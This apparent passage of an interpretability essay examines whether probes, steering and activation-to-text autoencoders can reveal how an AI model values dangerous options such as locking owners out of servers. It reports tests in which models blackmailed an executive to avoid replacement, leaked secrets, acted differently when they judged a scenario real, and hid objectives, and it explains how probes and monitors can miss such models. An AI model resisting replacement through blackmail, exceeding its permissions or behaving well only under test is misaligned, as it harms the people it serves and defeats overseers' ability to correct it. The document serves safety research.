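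Even if ten descriptions of an option produce the same order, the next one may not. If one in ten of all faithful descriptions would reverse the order, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This is a serious gap if someone is searching for a wording that will persuade the model to act.

All ten readings may also agree because the network extracts almost nothing from an unfamiliar description and gives a score near its average whatever the wording. To detect this, researchers can change the meaning while keeping most of the words, for example by replacing "lock the owners out of their servers for good" with "let the owners into their servers for good". If the reading hardly changes, its stability across paraphrases is weak evidence of how the network values the lockout.

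## What would a reading establish, and what would it leave open?

Suppose researchers describe to a model the option of permanently locking a company's owners out of their servers, and a value probe scores it well above leaving the servers alone. This ranking holds across accurate descriptions of the options and across conversations. The score alone would not establish that the model would take the servers if it could, nor would a low score establish that the model was safe. Either conclusion also requires that the activations really contain information about the options' value, that the network use it when choosing, and that nothing else outweigh it when the chance comes.

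### Is the information there?

The usual evidence that activations contain a preference is a probe's accuracy on known options, and this figure can be badly wrong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studied a small language model that runs its layers four times for every token. The model read two replies to the same request, and Kirin tested whether its activations revealed which one a person had preferred. This is a person's preference, not the model's, but the method is much the same. The first version of the paper reported that a small network reading the activations picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe 84.5%. The corrected figures, from November 2026, are 64.7% and 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

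Most of the small network's apparent success came from the order of the replies. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first, and it had learned to favour whichever came first. A positive score counts as a choice of the first reply, and this bias added 1.26 to the score on average. If the content of the replies contributed −0.5, which favours the wrong reply, the total would still be 0.76 and the test would count the choice as correct. With the preferred reply always second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

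The linear probe had a different fault. It reads the difference Δ between the activations for the two replies. Kirin had entered each pair twice, as Δ and as −Δ, and then split the entries between fitting and testing without keeping each pair together. Because w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), a probe that had fitted one entry of a pair was bound to get the other right.

A mistake can also make a probe look weaker than it is. The second version of the paper cut long conversations at 384 tokens, which sometimes removed the replies. After the cut, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs contained two identical texts, though some of these had been identical before it. The scoring counted every such pair as an error, which lowered the linear probe's accuracy by four to five points.

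Kirin had first checked for an order effect by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores moved in opposite directions, as expected (r = −0.94), but this check could not have detected the habit, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Kirin found these errors by rerunning the tests against recorded human choices. Researchers have no recorded choice for an option the model has never been offered, so they need to find such errors on familiar options first.

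The corrected paper also explains why a linear probe can't show whether a model stores a value for each reply or only a comparison between the two. Scoring the difference gives

w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂

which is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting. Kirin therefore compared two small nonlinear networks. One that read both replies together was right 0.7 percentage points more often than one that scored them separately, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which leaves the question open. This matters for new options, because a probe's score for a single option means little if the network only ever compares options.

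Other preference probes have done better. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to judge the quality of texts and to test common-sense reasoning. Across models from four families, the probes consistently beat the models' own written judgements, and they kept working when the type of text changed. This supports reading judgements from activations, though a model can judge a text to be good without favouring the outcome it describes.

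### Does the network use it?

A probe can also succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a network's activations. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, such as "noun" and "verb", its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about how the network represents grammar.

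Researchers could adapt this to value by giving each topic a random number in place of its real utilities. Suppose a probe's scores correlate with the real utilities at 0.87 and with the random numbers at 0.80. Most of its success could then come from recognising topics. If researchers leave a topic out of the fitting, the probe could predict that topic's random number only by luck. This is one reason success on left-out topics is stronger evidence than success on left-out tasks.

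Control tasks test only the probe, not whether the network uses what the probe reads. Steering gives some evidence of use, because if shifting activations along the probe's direction changes the choice, later layers must be able to respond to that direction. But this does not show that the direction drives the choice when the network runs without steering.

A push no larger than the natural differences between options is more informative than a very strong one. Suppose the probe's readings are on the same scale as the fitted utilities, and the two variances in the Thurstonian formula add to 1. An option with a natural lead of 1 is then chosen about 84% of the time. If the network relies on the signal in the way the probe assumes, adding 1 to the reading of one of two equally valued options should also raise its share from 50% to about 84%. If the share rises only to 54%, the push had the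 same effect as a natural lead of about 0.1. Either most of the preference works through other directions, or the researchers pushed along a poor one.

Steering Gemma along its preference vector shifted its choices accordingly, but removing the vector hardly changed them. Several probes can also fit familiar tasks about equally well. The direction researchers happen to pick may therefore not be the one that matters most for a new option.

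Researchers can also look at what a feature connects to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering it will change behaviour. If a supposed value feature has hardly any such connections, researchers have reason to doubt that it drives choices. Strong connections show that the feature could affect a choice, but not that it does for a particular option.

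### Would the model choose it?

A network that uses its value signal may still not pursue what it values, and one reason is that it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a model assigns 10 to controlling the servers, −2 to trying and failing, and 0 to doing nothing. With a 5% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4, so the model leaves the servers alone. If a more capable version has a 50% chance, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so it tries to take control, even though it values control no more than the first version does. Reading that value in the first version could therefore reveal a risk that tests of its behaviour would miss, but anyone predicting its behaviour from that value alone would wrongly expect it to try.

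In some agents, the part that estimates value doesn't choose the actions, as the CoinRun agent showed when it ran on through the wall. In others, the choice depends on what else is available. Suppose a model's utilities are 0.4 for accepting its replacement, 1.0 for blackmailing the person responsible and 1.5 for appealing to the board. It will usually choose blackmail if only the first two options are available, but appeal to the board if all three are, even though the utility of blackmail hasn't changed.

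Blackmail is the best-known example from tests of real models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive would replace it later that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and in 86% when the threat of replacement was the only motive.

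The researchers had deliberately closed off other courses of action. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Fortune (2025) quotes their caveat that real deployments usually offer more alternatives, so a model might find another way. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. A value reading for "blackmail an executive" therefore has little use unless it includes the circumstances in which the model would face the choice.

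Competing considerations can also carry different weights in different cases. After Anthropic added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage, disclose confidential information or endanger people, Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, but its rate of leaking secret documents to a rival fell only from 96% to 75%. If we treat each scenario as a choice between two options in the Thurstonian model, again with variances that add up to 1, the instructions lowered the relative value of blackmail by about 2.1 and that of leaking by about 1.1. A researcher who measured the effect of the instructions in one scenario and assumed it was the same in the other would be wrong by about a factor of two.

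Some models wrote that the harmful act was unethical and then carried it out. A probe that correctly detected this disapproval would have predicted the wrong choice.

### Described and real opportunities

A value reading usually comes from a description of an opportunity, and a model may behave differently when it treats the opportunity as real. Anthropic examined this in 500 runs of the blackmail scenario. It told Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to work out which before acting.

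| What the model stated | Share of runs | Rate of blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The scenario is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

These percentages correspond to blackmail in about 59 of the 107 runs in which the model stated that the scenario was real, and in about 21 of the 324 in which it stated that the scenario was a test. A reading taken while the model treats an option as hypothetical could therefore badly understate how likely the model is to take that option when it believes the situation is real.

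The experiment doesn't show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs. The model reached its own verdict in each run, and noticing how contrived the emails were might have led it both to the verdict "evaluation" and to more cautious behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice. Every run was a simulation, including those the model called real.

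Asking the question seems to have changed the model's behaviour. In the 431 runs where the model gave a verdict, it used blackmail about 19% of the time, compared with 86% or more in versions without the question.

More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic acknowledges in a 2026 follow-up that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones. The follow-up focuses on transcripts in which the model does not mention being tested, which Anthropic says is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Behaviour outside simulations has also become more relevant. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had acted against its company as in these tests. By December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cited cases in which Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems.

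### Does a low score mean that the model is safe?

A low score may mean only that the probe has missed something. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes fitted on ordinary cases can miss a model that represents a harmful act as good.

A low score is less reassuring the more often the probe gives low scores to dangerous models. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models would lock the owners out if they could. The probe gives a low score to 40 of these 100 and to 810 of the other 900. Of the 850 models with low scores, 40 are dangerous, so a low score reduces the risk from 10% to about 4.7%. Of the 150 models with high scores, 60 are dangerous, so a high score raises the risk to 40%.

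The developer can't measure these error rates directly, because that would require dangerous models that had already been given the opportunity. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave and test the probe on them, but a model that came to favour the lockout in another way might represent it differently. If the probe misses 80 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 40, the risk after a low score is about 9%, almost the same as before the test.

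A dangerous option may also score low but not low enough to be safe. In the Thurstonian model with variances that add up to 1, an option whose mean is 3.1 below its rival's is still chosen about once in 1,000 choices. If a widely used system faces that choice 1,000 times, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it picks the dangerous option at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the true gap is 2.3 instead of 3.1, the system picks that option about once in 100 choices. An error of 0.8 in the estimated gap can thus change the expected number of dangerous choices tenfold, even though it would hardly matter for predicting which of two essays a model prefers to write.

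### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question that researchers fitted it to answer. Tools that turn activations into ordinary sentences can reveal considerations that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One receives the activations h at a single token and writes a short explanation z. The other sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average squared error

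‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. An explanation that leaves out important information makes the activations harder to rebuild.

The researchers measured success as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions miss a substantial part of the variation, which could include how favourable an option is to the model. The training also rewards explanations only for being useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true.

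The explanations sometimes invent details. For a passage on Korean history, one referred to a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the original text, but they can't check claims about what the model is considering against any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more often correct when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recur at several tokens, so they read the explanations for themes and repeated claims.

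The most relevant application for value readings is detecting whether a model suspects a test. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but explanations of its activations described the situation as a constructed scenario. Explanations of this kind appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model's own text never raised the possibility of a test. The rate was 4% in transcripts of real coding work.

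The model's true belief about whether it is being tested can't be observed, so the researchers checked whether their measurement of it changed as expected. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the changes were small and may be noise. The rates are still useful only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the method even detected less awareness than the model expressed in its own text, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

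The explanations can also guide steering. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered along the difference. This worked about half the time. Replacing the activations with the rebuilt ones had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently at a different layer of an older model. In another test, the system prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model much more likely to give the odd number. The edit didn't mention either answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the incentive instead of just promoting a particular word.

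Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a model with a hidden objective, much like the one that had learned to exploit reward models. Agents given the explanations could discover the objective without searching the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them do this. However, explanations from a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned the model's individual quirks. So if no explanation mentions seizing the servers, the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer.

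A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it has little room to introduce unsupported claims compared with this method. It also gives a number, whereas a sentence such as "the model finds this plan appealing" doesn't show whether the plan would beat the alternatives. This method's explanations may pick up information that activations encode in a nonlinear way, which a linear probe would miss, but they require a lot of computation, at around 500 tokens of text for each token examined. The Jacobian lens requires less, using one linear map per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Listed concepts such as "server" or "lock" are descriptive, so they still wouldn't show whether the model favours the lockout.

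The need for such tools is growing, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain networks to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

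### What a reading can support

Given these limits, a reading is most useful for deciding what to examine next. A developer who cannot test a thousand options could rank them by their scores and offer the model the safe ones near the top. Researchers should record their predictions before they see the model's choices. If a probe correctly predicts five choices between separate pairs of options, guessing at random would do as well about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The best test would use pairs from kinds of option that the researchers left out when fitting the probe, especially if those pairs share features such as permanence or lack of consent with the option that is too dangerous to offer.

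A high score for a dangerous option can justify precautions even if it is probably a false alarm. In the example with 1,000 models, 60% of the high scores were false alarms, but withholding permanent server access from all 150 models with high scores might do little harm compared with one lockout. A high score would also be a reason to look for a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an investigation that began this way, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, and confirmed the suspicion when they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

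Readings can also provide evidence against a specific hypothesis. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might suggest that it had planned to deceive the user. But the explanations mentioned deception only at the reported answer, not before it. A separate method traced the answer mainly to a calculation the model had made before it used the tool. These results make a plan to deceive less likely, although the explanations could have missed one.

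For the servers, researchers could test the hypothesis that permanence makes no difference to the model, using matched pairs of safe options as for power. If permanence shifts both the readings and the choices, the hypothesis is probably false. The claim that the model would never lock anyone out is much harder to test this way, because it covers every description, conversation and set of alternatives the model might encounter.
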